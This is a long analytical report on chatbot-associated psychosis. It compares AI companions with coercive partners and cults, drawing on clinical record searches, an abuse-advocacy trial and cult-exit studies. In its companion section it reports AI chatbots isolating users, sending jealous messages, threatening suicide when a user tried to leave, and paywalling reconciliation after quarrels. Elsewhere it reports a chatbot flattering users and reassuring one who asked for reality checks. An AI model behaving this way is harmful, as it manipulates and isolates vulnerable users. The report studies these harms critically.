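These reports are almost no use for estimating a user's chance of recovery. Only eight (4.3%) mentioned recovery and another 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, so at least 147 gave no outcome. People typically wrote about four months after symptoms began, and some may have recovered since. The reports are also a poor guide to how often chatbots challenge users' beliefs. Only three described a chatbot doing so, but someone whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion in the first week would have little reason to fill in a form about harm.

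Relatives and friends reported isolation in 84.4% of cases, and users in 30.5%. Part of this gap may come from the questions. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, and listed isolation again among the harms to tick. If users did not get the same prompts, they would have mentioned isolation less often even if they were just as isolated. But relatives and friends also reported loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognizes they are ill, much more often than users did (60.0% against 22.1%), and the relatives' form had no direct question about that.

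These figures come from different cases, though, so they don't compare a person's own account with a relative's account of the same case. Relatives may write mainly about people too ill to write for themselves. If so, the gap shows that those cases were more severe and is little evidence of who noticed first.

### Rates without a denominator

Neither hospital search gives the risk of using a chatbot. What it gives is a product of three shares:

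$$\text{recorded rate} = \text{share who use chatbots} \times \text{share of users harmed} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

The Danish search found recorded harm in 38 of 54,000 patients, or 0.07%. If every patient used chatbots and staff recorded every harm, that would also be the risk among users. If half the patients used them and staff recorded one harm in ten, the risk would be 0.0007/(0.5 × 0.1), or 1.4%, twenty times as high. Some of the 38 might have got worse without chatbots, and removing them would lower both estimates.

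The real shares are unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey at a German psychotherapy clinic, cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, but notes that figures for patients are largely missing. The Danish staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbot use. Østergaard calls the recorded cases the "tip of the iceberg" and attributes the rise in such notes over time partly to greater staff awareness.

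Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, but this is an even worse estimate of the risk to typical users. Staff have good reason to record that ChatGPT told a patient he was a prophet, but little reason to record that a patient asked it for a recipe, so the notes probably overrepresent harmful use.

Vanderbilt found that 61% of patients with AI psychosis were in a first episode. This figure does not measure a first-episode patient's risk of AI psychosis, which could still be tiny. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many first-episode patients the hospital treated and how many of them used chatbots. The King's College analysis has no denominator for calculating risk, because everyone who filled in the form was reporting harm.

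The sources also can't simply be added together, because their cases appear to overlap. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who had seven such patients in one year, and these seven are probably among the 28. Another of its cases is almost certainly the San Francisco patient whom Pierre and colleagues treated.

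The most serious gap in the evidence on protective factors is the lack of heavy users who came to no harm. Vanderbilt's 17 neutral users come closest, but they all had psychosis, and uses such as looking up recipes are a poor comparison for chatting until dawn.

### Which came first

People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, avoid their friends and search for an explanation of strange experiences. A chatbot that answers at 4 a.m. would appeal to someone in that state. So the illness may cause the heavy use, which could make chatbots look dangerous even if they did no harm.

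Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, heavy users could have a much higher rate of it, because people who are becoming psychotic might use chatbots more. For example, if half of 1,000 people who are becoming psychotic use a chatbot heavily, and 5% of 100,000 other people do, then 500 of the 5,500 heavy users are becoming psychotic (about 9%), compared with 500 of the other 95,500 people (about 0.5%). The rate among heavy users would be about seventeen times as high, but taking away their chatbots would not prevent any cases.

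Caldwell and Ho (2025) point out in *Machine madness* that delusions also take their content from whatever is in the news. The 28 Vanderbilt patients whose delusions featured AI without any recorded chatbot use fit this well. A third factor may contribute to both the chatbot use and the illness, and Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) cautions that media reports may omit a family history of delusions or schizophrenia.

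By definition, the 18 patients in the amplifier cases already had symptoms that the chatbot then appeared to worsen, so the chatbot didn't start their illness. Whether it made the illness worse depends on how they would have fared without it, and a psychotic episode often gets worse by itself. Even in the three catalyst cases, early symptoms may have gone unnoticed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

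Causation may well run in both directions at once. Sheffield's explanation implies this, since the patient's confusion leads them to the chatbot and its answers then deepen the confusion. Separating the two effects would require a dated record of what the person believed before the long conversations started, and hospital notes usually begin too late to provide one.

The direction of causation matters more for some protections than for others. Cutting down on chatbot use helps only if the use is doing harm, but noticing a sudden rise in use can help either way, because it may be an early sign of illness even if the chatbot isn't the cause.

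### Who could notice, and when

Relatives are well placed to notice such a change. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that Østergaard has had many inquiries since 2023 from chatbot users and "especially from their relatives". These inquiries and the gap in reported isolation make it plausible that relatives often see trouble before the user does, but they don't show that noticing it protects anyone. Nearly half of the second-hand reports describe a relationship that had broken down. People with nobody close to them would never appear in these reports, so the data cannot show whether they fare worse.

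Relatives also miss problems that users report. Users reported compulsive use in 21.1% of cases, while relatives reported it in 4.4%. Twenty users but only one relative said the chatbot had encouraged harm, presumably because relatives rarely read the chats. A clinician would probably learn more from talking to both, with the patient's agreement, than from either alone.

Sleep loss appears in 15.7% of the King's College reports, and the raters agreed on it more than on almost anything else (kappa 0.80). The relatives' form didn't ask about sleep, so the true share is probably higher. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, which Morrin and Østergaard co-wrote, lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from people as changes that may come before a marked collapse. Sleep loss can help bring on an episode, but it can also be a symptom of mania or the result of chatting all night.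 So protecting sleep is a sensible precaution with little downside, though none of these data sets tests whether it prevents delusions.

The evidence on stimulants is weaker. They recur in individual cases, such as the San Francisco patient's prescribed medication and the British patient's cocaine, but neither hospital search has a published count of stimulant use, and the King's College analysis did not code for it. A doctor who prescribes a stimulant can reasonably ask about sleep and late-night chatbot use, but it is too early to call the combination of stimulants and chatbot use an established risk.

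The Vanderbilt results give the best reason to ask patients about AI use early. Longer interviews may explain part of the excess of first episodes, but 17 of the 28 patients were in one, and that is when a clinic knows least about a patient's habits. Like the clinicians who published case reports, Sheffield recommends asking patients about their AI use, and doing so regularly. She also suggests first acknowledging what the patient is going through, so that they can begin to turn to clinicians and family for explanations. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* structures the conversation around what the patient uses AI for, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their grasp of reality, and how they are functioning.

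No one knows whether such questions improve recovery. But they take only a few minutes and would help clinicians distinguish patients who are learning about their symptoms from those whose chatbot tells them to stop their medication. If clinics asked every new patient and recorded all the answers, including the uneventful ones, researchers would also have a denominator they now lack, the total number of patients who use chatbots.

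## Research on coercive control

Clinical records of chatbot use go back only a few years and contain little evidence about what protects people. Research on controlling partners is much older and includes a randomized trial of help for women leaving a shelter. This research concerns human abusers, so it can only suggest protections for users of AI companions, and how well those suggestions apply depends on how closely a companion resembles a controlling partner.

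### Control as a pattern

The sociologist Evan Stark set out the theory of coercive control in a 2007 book. Stark and Hester restate its two main definitions in *Coercive Control* (2019). Coercion is "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response". Control means "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly", such as taking a partner's wages or deciding whom she may see. When the two occur together, Stark argues, the victim lives in a "condition of unfreedom" and feels trapped.

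Suppose a man reads his partner's messages every evening, gives her a fixed sum for groceries, asks for the receipts, and sulks for days whenever she visits her sister. Last year he also pushed her once. A police force that counts assaults will record the push as one minor incident, but not that she has stopped visiting her sister because he won't speak to her for a week after each visit.

Hester and a colleague found that police in northern England treated each domestic abuse complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face punishment after his fiftieth offense than after his first. More than 96% of cases dropped out between the call to the police and a conviction. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behavior in a relationship a crime in 2015, and Scotland passed a broader law in 2018.

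The theory could apply to chatbots, even though they can't hit anyone, because coercive control doesn't always involve physical violence. Stark and Hester estimate that violence plays little or no part in 25 to 30% of cases. In a Finnish survey, older women whose partners had last assaulted them an average of ten years earlier reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners still assaulted them. In a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona, 80% of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats after the separation had lived with moderate to high control but little or no physical violence during the marriage.

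### Measuring control and freedom

Researchers do not agree on how to measure coercive control. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon (2019), in *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, cite a review that found 22 ways of defining and measuring it. The Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS) notes that some studies use a measure of psychological abuse instead.

The choice of questions affects the results. One analysis of a US survey used nine questions about nonviolent control tactics and concluded that 22% of women had experienced controlling violence from a former husband, compared with 5.4% of men from a former wife. A British analysis had only two suitable questions, on whether a partner had repeatedly belittled the person until they felt worthless and whether a partner had frightened them with threats. Among people who reported any abuse, about 30% of women and 6% of men said yes to both.

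Sharp-Jeffs, Kelly and Klein (2017), in *Long journeys toward freedom*, measured a victim's "space for action", meaning what she was still free to do. Their questionnaire has 39 items in seven areas, including money, parenting, relationships and the wider community, according to ANSIRH's *Space for Action Scale*. They gave this questionnaire and a scale of coercive control to 100 women who had used domestic violence services, and followed them for three years. The two scores were significantly correlated, but freedom did not grow steadily once a woman had left. Stark and Hester report that over 90% of the women in this research suffered abuse after separating.

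This approach would also suit companion use, where hours of use are a poor measure of harm. A clinician could ask what a patient used to do freely and no longer does. The questionnaire would need testing on chatbot users, since it was written for women with abusive partners.

### A randomized trial of advocates

The strongest evidence on what protects victims comes from a trial in Michigan (Sullivan and Bybee, 2000, *Using a Longitudinal Data Set to Further Our Understanding of the Trajectory*). It followed 278 women who had spent at least one night in a shelter. In the six months before they arrived, 48% had been raped and 40% had been threatened with a gun or knife. After her first interview, each woman opened a sealed envelope to learn whether she would work with an advocate. The interviewers didn't know the assignments in advance. Advocates worked with 143 of the women, and the other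 135 had no further contact with the project until their next interview.

The advocates were female undergraduates with a semester of training. Each worked with one woman for four to six hours a week over ten weeks, on whatever the woman wanted to change. Around the seventh week, the advocate began to step back so the woman could carry on alone.

Sullivan and Bybee illustrate the work through the case of Jane, a 26-year-old with two small children. Her boyfriend had cut her off from friends and family, made her quit her job as a receptionist and stopped her from renewing her driver's license. He was still stalking her, so Jane and her advocate first got a restraining order. They called the police every day to check that the order was in the computer system. Then they looked for work and childcare. On these errands Jane met other young mothers, some of whom became friends.

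The researchers interviewed the women six times over two years and kept about 95% of them in the study. They published the main results in *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners* (1999). Compared with women who had not worked with advocates, those who had experienced less violence, had more social support and a better quality of life, and found it easier to get help such as housing or legal advice. More than twice as many of them went the full two years without violence.

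The average effect on renewed abuse was smaller. In the later analysis, the standardized coefficient was −0.06 at one year, which was not statistically significant, and −0.11 at two years. Because about half the women had advocates, the two-year coefficient means that women with advocates experienced roughly a fifth of a standard deviation less abuse than those without.

Sullivan and Bybee also tried to find out how the advocates had reduced abuse. They fitted a model in which an advocate improves a woman's social support and access to resources, these improve her quality of life, and a better quality of life makes renewed abuse less likely. The strength of each route is the product of the strengths of its links. At two years, 67% of the effect on abuse ran through social support alone, 16% through resources alone and 17% through both. Bybee and Sullivan (2002) reach the same broad conclusion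 in *Process Through Which an Advocacy Intervention Resulted in Positive Change*.

The trial is good evidence that advocates reduced abuse for two years, but only suggestive evidence that new social support was the reason. Because only access to an advocate was assigned at random, something else could have both increased a woman's social support and reduced the abuse. For example, a woman whose abuser moved to another state might find it easier both to see people and to stay safe.

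The effect on abuse seems not to have lasted. After three years the researchers interviewed 124 of the 141 women from the first half of the trial. Those who had worked with advocates still reported more social support (5.48 against 5.09 on a seven-point scale) and a somewhat better quality of life. But the two groups no longer differed significantly in physical abuse, which 36% of all the women interviewed had suffered in the previous six months. With half the sample, the researchers could easily have missed a small remaining benefit. Still, a program for companion users modeled on this trial should probably continue or resume support after ten weeks.

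There is little independent confirmation. *A systematic review of intimate partner violence interventions* lists a 1992 evaluation by Sullivan and colleagues, in which 40% of women with advocates and 51% of those without experienced physical violence after leaving the shelter, a difference that was not significant. The 141 women in that evaluation are almost certainly the first half of the same trial, so it is not a replication.

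A lighter program in Hong Kong offered one 30-minute session and twelve weekly phone calls from a social worker. *Improving mental health outcomes of Chinese women survivors of intimate partner violence* reports that depressive symptoms fell significantly compared with usual care, but by too little to matter clinically. Phone calls alone may be a poor substitute for having someone go with a woman to the housing office.

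### Friends and relatives who keep in touch

Isolation makes abuse easier to hide and harder to escape, and women in earlier studies said help from family or friends had been very useful in leaving. Sullivan and Bybee used the Michigan data on women's circumstances at two years to predict abuse at three years, controlling for whether abuse was already going on. Each additional person who gave a woman practical help was associated with odds of later abuse at least a third lower, as was each additional person with whom she could discuss personal matters. Each person who "made things hard" for her was associated with odds about 50% higher.

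A woman's general satisfaction with her support did not predict later abuse in this analysis, although the same measure had accounted for much of the advocates' effect at two years. The three-year sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, having people who can drive her to an appointment or let her sleep on the sofa protects a woman in a way that feeling supported does not. That would matter for companion users, who may feel well supported while seeing fewer people.

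Relatives often wonder whether to give an ultimatum such as "it's him or us". The trial gives reasonable, though indirect, support for staying in touch on the other person's terms. The advocates did not make their help conditional on leaving. Some of the women were still involved with the men who had abused them, and Sullivan and Bybee reject the assumption that leaving is every woman's only option. However, the trial did not compare relatives who issued ultimatums with relatives who stayed in contact without them, or record what the people who made things hard had done. An ultimatum is also risky because a person who refuses it loses a tie that might have protected them.

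### Tactic by tactic

The best material for comparing AI companions with controlling partners comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a small University of Washington study. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Chen and Hiniker did not set out to test Stark's theory, so this report goes beyond their analysis in matching the companions' behavior to the tactics of controlling partners.

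Among the tactics of coercive control, isolation most closely matches how AI companions behave. A 23-year-old woman told her companion that her parents opposed her going to a concert. It replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. In some cases companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user. They did not always discourage other relationships. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

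Monitoring is a weaker match. A 21-year-old Character.AI user visited her boyfriend in another city and got phone notifications from her companion asking where she was and why she was with "a person and not me". She had earlier begun calling him "my boy best friend" because the companion responded better to that than to "my boyfriend". Changing her words to avoid jealous replies resembles how people manage a controlling partner. But her lie worked because the companion's only information was what she typed, while a partner who searches her phone would be harder to deceive.

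The clearest example of a rule for daily life comes from another 21-year-old on Character.AI. She said she was putting on a dress for a party, and the companion told her that she looked like an idiot and should change because she would attract attention. In one British prosecution that Stark and Hester describe, the victim had stopped wearing makeup or doing her hair to avoid making her partner jealous. Chen and Hiniker do not report whether the Character.AI user changed her dress.

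When she tried to end the relationship, the same companion wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." This is a recognizable coercive threat, and it frightened her even though she knew the character wasn't real. She left, and later said she was scared to try such a relationship again. This happened to one of 16 participants. Another user had created the character, modeled on a mentally ill figure from a book.

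Requests for care were more typical. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and wouldn't accept her answer no matter how often she swore she did. When a man mentioned to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether "you'll stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved, and he started asking what was worrying it. Research on abusive couples, both same-sex and heterosexual, describes a similar unwritten rule that makes the victim responsible for the abuser's emotional life.

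Some users also faced pressure over sex and money. Two women objected when their companions kept turning conversations sexual, but it continued. Another user's AI boyfriend would "block" her after quarrels, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. This resembles the exploitation in Stark's definition, except that the money goes to a company.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The category is older than chatbots and includes pop-ups that make people feel guilty for declining an offer, and characters in children's apps who press a child to do something. It also covers practices that nobody would call abuse, such as ending nearly every reply with another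 question.

The study shows that these behaviors occur across several products, but not how often. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker also did not compare people who saw more of these tactics with people who saw fewer, so they cannot say whether the tactics led to isolation or harmful dependence.

### Where the comparison fails

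An AI companion cannot use physical force to control a user, as an abusive partner can. One woman in the Michigan trial was murdered by an intimate partner a week into the program. Three years later, 22% of the women no longer involved with their abusers said the men had tried to harass or intimidate them in the previous six months. A companion can send notifications, but the user can switch them off. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their AI relationships, and none reported any retaliation.

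Even nonviolent coercive control is only partly comparable to the influence of an AI companion. A husband who never hits his wife may still hold the bank card, the car keys and the threat of a custody fight. A companion has none of these and depends on the user's attachment. In interviews with divorcing mothers described by Stark and Hester, the most common pattern was "constraint through commitment", in which one or both partners restricted each other or themselves to keep the marriage going. "Constraint through force", in which husbands deprived their wives of freedom, was rarer. Most of what Chen and Hiniker recorded looks more like constraint through commitment, which can still make it hard to leave. One Kindroid user wanted to quit the app but went back because his companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

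Intent also differs. The abuser Stark describes adapts his tactics to what he knows about his partner to dominate her. A language model can produce a jealous message without any such aim, perhaps because its training data contain many jealous lovers or because a user wrote a jealous character. The company has a clear commercial interest, but it may never have planned that message. Chen and Hiniker say that companies designed these systems to retain users, but they studied users and chats, not the companies' design decisions. The paywall after a quarrel is strong circumstantial evidence of a commercial motive. The suicide threat is much weaker evidence, though a company can still be at fault for failing to prevent it.

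Coercive control in the full sense may be more likely when a person uses AI against someone else. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents a test of 110 requests, some for help manipulating someone and the rest for protection from manipulation. Its labels, such as isolation and dependency-building, draw partly on Stark's theory. On a small, locally run model, a filter designed for these harms raised the rate of protective replies by 39.1 percentage points over a general safety instruction. The same labels could also help score a companion's own messages, but the test did not measure this.

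### Protections that carry over

Ties to friends and family are the best candidate for protecting users. Advocates probably reduced abuse mainly by strengthening these ties, and the benefit to social support was still visible after three years. Companion users don't need shelter from a chatbot, so ties would help them somewhat differently. Friends would offer another source of comfort, notice when the user stops doing things, and disagree when the chatbot doesn't. A relative who keeps in touch without demanding that the user delete the app is closer to the Michigan model than one who sets a deadline.

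Practical help probably carries over to companion users too, if it starts from what the user wants. Someone may talk to a companion until dawn because he works nights, can't afford therapy or is afraid of groups. If he is afraid of groups, going with him to a first meeting addresses his reason for turning to the chatbot, which a lecture on AI does not. The digital safety plan for the 19-year-old who confided in Noah likewise included an in-person group. The Michigan result makes it more plausible that such help works, but the study measured violence by men, so it gives no reason to expect an effect of the same size here.

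An easy exit matters in both settings, and providing one costs a company far less than providing housing costs a city. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. Cancelling a subscription should be simple, and companions should not respond to a goodbye with a message meant to induce guilt, a tactic other researchers have studied in experiments. These recommendations are reasonable given the interviews, but Chen and Hiniker did not test them. Users should also be the ones who decide when to leave, since the closure of Soulmate left some of its users grieving.

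Restraining orders, refuges and secret plans for leaving do not carry over to AI companions, because they protect against a person who may follow and attack. Criminal punishment of the abuser does not carry over either. A court cannot punish a chatbot, so legal pressure has to fall on the company. Advocates for abuse victims also never had to persuade anyone to give up a false belief. A user who thinks a chatbot has chosen him for a mission may need something closer to exit counseling, which grew out of work with people leaving cults.

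## Research on leaving cults

How relatives should respond when someone is in a cult depends partly on how strong a hold the cult has on its members. There is some case for removing members by force if they can no longer choose for themselves, but if most leave on their own within a couple of years, relatives would do better to stay in touch and wait. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, and some object even to the word "cult". Sociologists often prefer "new religious movement", while critics use "high-control group" for a group that demands obedience in most areas of life.

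### Theories of how groups hold members

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton studied how the Chinese Communists tried to remake people's political beliefs, a program they called thought reform. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes eight features of the environment in which this took place and proposes them as criteria for judging any other environment.

Milieu control, which Lifton considers the most basic, restricts what people see, read, hear and say, and eventually what they admit to themselves. In mystical manipulation, leaders who believe that history or God has chosen them stage experiences that seem spontaneous. The demand for purity divides everything into good and evil, and the cult of confession obliges people to expose their private thoughts. The group treats its doctrine as a "sacred science" that nobody may question. It loads the language with phrases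 that end discussion, such as "bourgeois mentality" for any wish to express oneself. Under "doctrine over person", members must distrust any experience that contradicts the doctrine. In the "dispensing of existence", the group claims the right to decide who deserves to exist.

Steven Hassan, an American counselor, turned similar ideas into a checklist called the BITE model, which covers control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church had recruited him in 1974 as a 19-year-old student. Freedom of Mind Resource Center's *Undoing Undue Influence and the BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* lists tactics under each heading, such as depriving members of sleep, keeping them away from former members, teaching them to chant when they have doubts, and alternating lavish praise with condemnation. The tactics under behavior range from dictating hairstyles to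 murder. The checklist has no threshold for how many tactics make a group's influence undue.

In his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2020) tried to validate the model. He recruited 1,044 people through his own websites, social media and online forums for former members of groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses. They rated 132 statements, such as "Critical thinking was rejected", from 1 (never) to 6 (always). About 83% said they were former members of a high-control group, and about 71% had grown up in their group.

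Hassan then ran a principal component analysis, which summarizes many answers with a few dimensions. With all 132 statements weighted equally, one dimension accounted for about 35% of the variance (46.3 of 132 units), far more than any other. He named this dimension "authoritarian control".

The result means that people who reported one kind of control tended to report the others. It doesn't show that the questionnaire can distinguish a controlling group from a harmless one. Hassan worded every statement so that a higher rating meant more control, so people who were angrier at their old group could have produced the same pattern by rating everything higher. He included some groups he considered harmless, such as the Boy Scouts, but did not report whether their members scored lower. Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to Hassan, also objects to the lack of a valid comparison group. Hassan acknowledges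 that the survey may have attracted people who already knew his model.

Hassan also has a financial interest in the BITE model, because he works as an expert witness and directs the Freedom of Mind Resource Center, a consulting and media company whose services draw on the model. His biography in Google Play's *Steven Hassan* calls BITE the first "scientifically validated construct" for evaluating authoritarian control, but his study does not justify that description.

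*Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) offers an explanation of why people go along with a cult's tactics, based on interviews and documents from Heaven's Gate. In 1997, 39 people in the group, including the leader, killed themselves in California. Lalich describes four things that reinforced one another: an emotional bond with the leaders, a doctrine that explained everything and promised salvation, explicit rules, and pressure from other members. Together they formed a "self-sealing system", in which members met no meaningful reality checks. For example, followers expected a spaceship to collect them soon, and when it didn't come, the core of the group kept waiting for decades.

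The leaders prescribed the exact diameter of a pancake, yet told followers that what they did was up to them. Lalich calls the followers' situation "bounded choice". They still made decisions, but they could no longer imagine a life outside the group, so leaving was not among their options. This plausibly explains why some people stayed to the end. But the group had shrunk by half or more when the leaders imposed strict rules in 1976, which means that many members did leave.

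### Evidence that most recruits leave

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the church that had recruited Hassan. Many people believed that the church brainwashed its members, who were popularly known as Moonies. A member suggested the study, but Barker insisted on independent funding and a complete list of the British membership from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers records that she also collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people at the church's workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one.

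In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979, where the brainwashing supposedly took place. Ninety percent did not join, and most who joined left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's review of her book (1984) puts the figures at 10% who joined for more than a week and 4% who were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", although she doubted that recruits had chosen entirely freely.

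Defenders of the brainwashing theory reply that a technique can exist even if it fails on most people. They also consider it remarkable that a brief workshop recruited 4% of those who attended, since these people gave up their careers. A low recruitment rate can't refute a theory about how groups keep their members. Barker's figures on departures are harder to answer, because about 60 of every 100 recruits were no longer full-time members after two years, though the other 40 may have been under strong pressure to stay.

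Part of the disagreement probably comes from studying different people. Barker's recruits were mostly young adults with families and friends outside the church. Most of Hassan's respondents had grown up in their groups and spent at least ten years there. Someone who joined at 22 can go home to her parents, but someone born into a group may lose her parents by leaving it.

In 1983, the American Psychological Association (APA) agreed to set up a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who testified about brainwashing in lawsuits against cults, led it. In February 1987, before ruling on the task force's report, the APA joined a court brief stating that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religions. It soon withdrew from the brief. That May, in a memorandum to the task force, the American Psychological Association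 (1987) rejected the report because it lacked "scientific rigor". One outside reviewer wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing, and another complained that the report drew strong conclusions from anecdotes and flawed research.

Some scholars, including Massimo Introvigne, later cited the memorandum as proof that the APA had declared brainwashing theories unscientific. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, point out that these scholars left out a sentence in which the board said it had too little information to take a position. Amitrani and Di Marzio are right that the APA rejected a report, not the theory. However, the board's statement does not support the theory either, and neither Hassan's survey nor Lalich's case study has since provided the missing evidence.

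### How members get out

Despite its weaknesses, Hassan's survey is consistent with Barker's conclusion that people mostly leave without a rescuer. The largest group (39.9%) said they had become disillusioned, and 28.2% had left after looking at information on the internet. Another 6.9% credited people who had never been members, and 5.9% credited former members. Only 1.6%, fewer than 20 people, had left through counseling. Respondents seem to have chosen one answer each, so someone who left after reading a former member's blog would probably be in the internet group.

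People often have doubts about a cult long before they leave it. *Cult membership* (2017), which draws on interviews with 31 former members, compares membership to addiction because people stay despite the damage. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes a tipping point for leaving that differs from person to person. Members find it harder to act on their doubts if they have a spouse and children in the group or broken friendships outside it. Still, CREST calls voluntary departure "both frequent and normal".

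Former members can supply facts that the group conceals. Hassan left in 1976 after falling asleep at the wheel of a fundraising van and hitting a truck. While he recovered at his sister's house, his father begged him to listen to several former members of the church, and he agreed in order to prove that he wasn't brainwashed. On the fifth day he concluded that Moon was a liar and so could not be the Messiah. Learning about Lifton's eight criteria had helped him compare his experience with what people had gone through in China. The crash may have mattered as much as the arguments, since it gave him weeks of rest away from the group.

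Hassan calls this a deprogramming. The word usually refers to something harsher. Parents paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to have an adult child kidnapped and locked up until the child renounced the group. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British organization for families of cult members, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist during an attempted deprogramming. Barker found that people who went through such attempts often returned to their movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. By her figures, many of them would have left anyway.

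Exit counseling developed as a voluntary alternative. The member agrees to talk, often with a former member present, and can end the conversation at any time. The counselor explains how the group recruits and controls people, and shares information the group has withheld. No randomized trial has compared exit counseling with no counseling, and its apparent success rate can mislead. If about 60 of every 100 new recruits leave within two years anyway, a counselor who saw 100 of them and had no effect could still report 60 successes.

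Family contact has somewhat better support. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, concludes that cult members are more likely to leave when a group outside can support them through the transition. Barker often mediated between parents and children who could no longer talk to each other, and she found that an outsider who understood both positions could frequently restore some communication. She observed this in her own practice, not in a controlled comparison. Members with warm families may also have been less committed to begin with.

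### Life after leaving

Studies of recovery rely mostly on former members who sought help or volunteered to take part, so they include few people who left, felt fine and thought little more about the group.

*Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of about an hour each with eleven former members in Sweden, nine of them women. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements and personal contacts. Seven had grown up in their groups, and the eleven had spent an average of 16 years inside. They described an "in-between time" after leaving, when they had lost one view of the world and not yet found another. Some attempted suicide, harmed themselves or drank too much during this period. New ties with relatives and friends, talking with other former members, and treatment for trauma helped, among other things, and some found the treatment life-changing.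 The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each of these contributed.

Former members' relationships with their partners may also affect their recovery. In *Cult experience*, Gasde (1997) studied 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group. Their distress had fallen since they left and was linked to their relationships with their spouses. A good marriage may help someone recover, or someone who is recovering may be easier to live with.

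The evidence for professional help is limited. Among 101 former members in Spain who answered questionnaires, those who had left with the help of counseling were no less distressed than those who had left on their own. The comparison was small, and the people who got counseling may have been worse off at the start.

Leaving can make a person look worse for a while. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a paper on Italian psychologists, notes that members can appear well adjusted while in a group that expects them to, then develop anxiety, depression or trauma symptoms after they leave. Allan Brooks likewise became suicidal after he stopped believing in his mathematical discovery.

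### A mission given by a chatbot

Some chatbot users become convinced that they have a special mission and are told that other people cannot understand, a documented pattern that strongly resembles cult recruitment. ChatGPT told Chad Nicholls, the software engineer, that he was "the only person" qualified to make certain discoveries. The 19-year-old patient who confided in a chatbot called Noah considered it the only one who understood him.

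The closest match to cults is the closed source of information. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks, it reassured him, so raising doubts gave him more reasons to believe. Lalich describes self-sealing systems as working this way. A warning that outsiders won't understand has a similar effect, because it gives the user a reason to dismiss their objections before hearing them. The steady praise resembles what Hassan calls love-bombing, and the user's special role resembles the sense of being chosen in Lifton's mystical manipulation.

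Unlike a cult member, a user of an AI companion doesn't belong to a group. Nobody watches him for signs of doubt or will shun him if he quits, so leaving should be easier than leaving a church that his wife and all his friends belong to. But the lack of a group also removes a common cause of disillusionment, since he never sees other members behave badly or give up.

There is also no leader with a plan. Moon wanted followers for a particular cause, whereas an AI company can profit from long conversations whatever the user comes to believe. A chatbot may also abandon the doctrine when challenged, which Moon's followers could hardly have expected of him. ChatGPT did so after Brooks showed it Gemini's verdict.

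The most important difference from a cult is that the user supplies much of the doctrine. The San Francisco patient who hoped to find her dead brother had pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him. A belief that comes from someone's own grief or ambition may be harder to give up than one learned from a stranger. Nobody else has held the belief, so there are also no former believers to expose it.

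These differences make the BITE checklist a poor test of whether a chatbot is exerting undue influence. Someone who hardly sleeps, hears constant praise and avoids his friends would match several items, but he may be staying up because he is becoming manic. The chat log would be more informative, since it shows whether the chatbot urged him to keep going or told him to go to bed.

### Protections by analogy

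Research on leaving cults has not tested any protection on chatbot users, so its suggestions apply to them only by analogy. The strength of each analogy depends on how good the evidence from cults is and whether the same mechanism could work with a chatbot.

Keeping in touch without demanding that the person renounce the belief is the best-supported approach. It is consistent with Barker's experience with families, the review's conclusion about outside support, and the trial of advocates for abused women. The mechanism applies well to AI companions, because a user who hears only from a chatbot has nobody to tell when he begins to doubt. A sister could ask him to show her the conversations and explain what he finds convincing, and invite him to dinner whatever she thinks of them.

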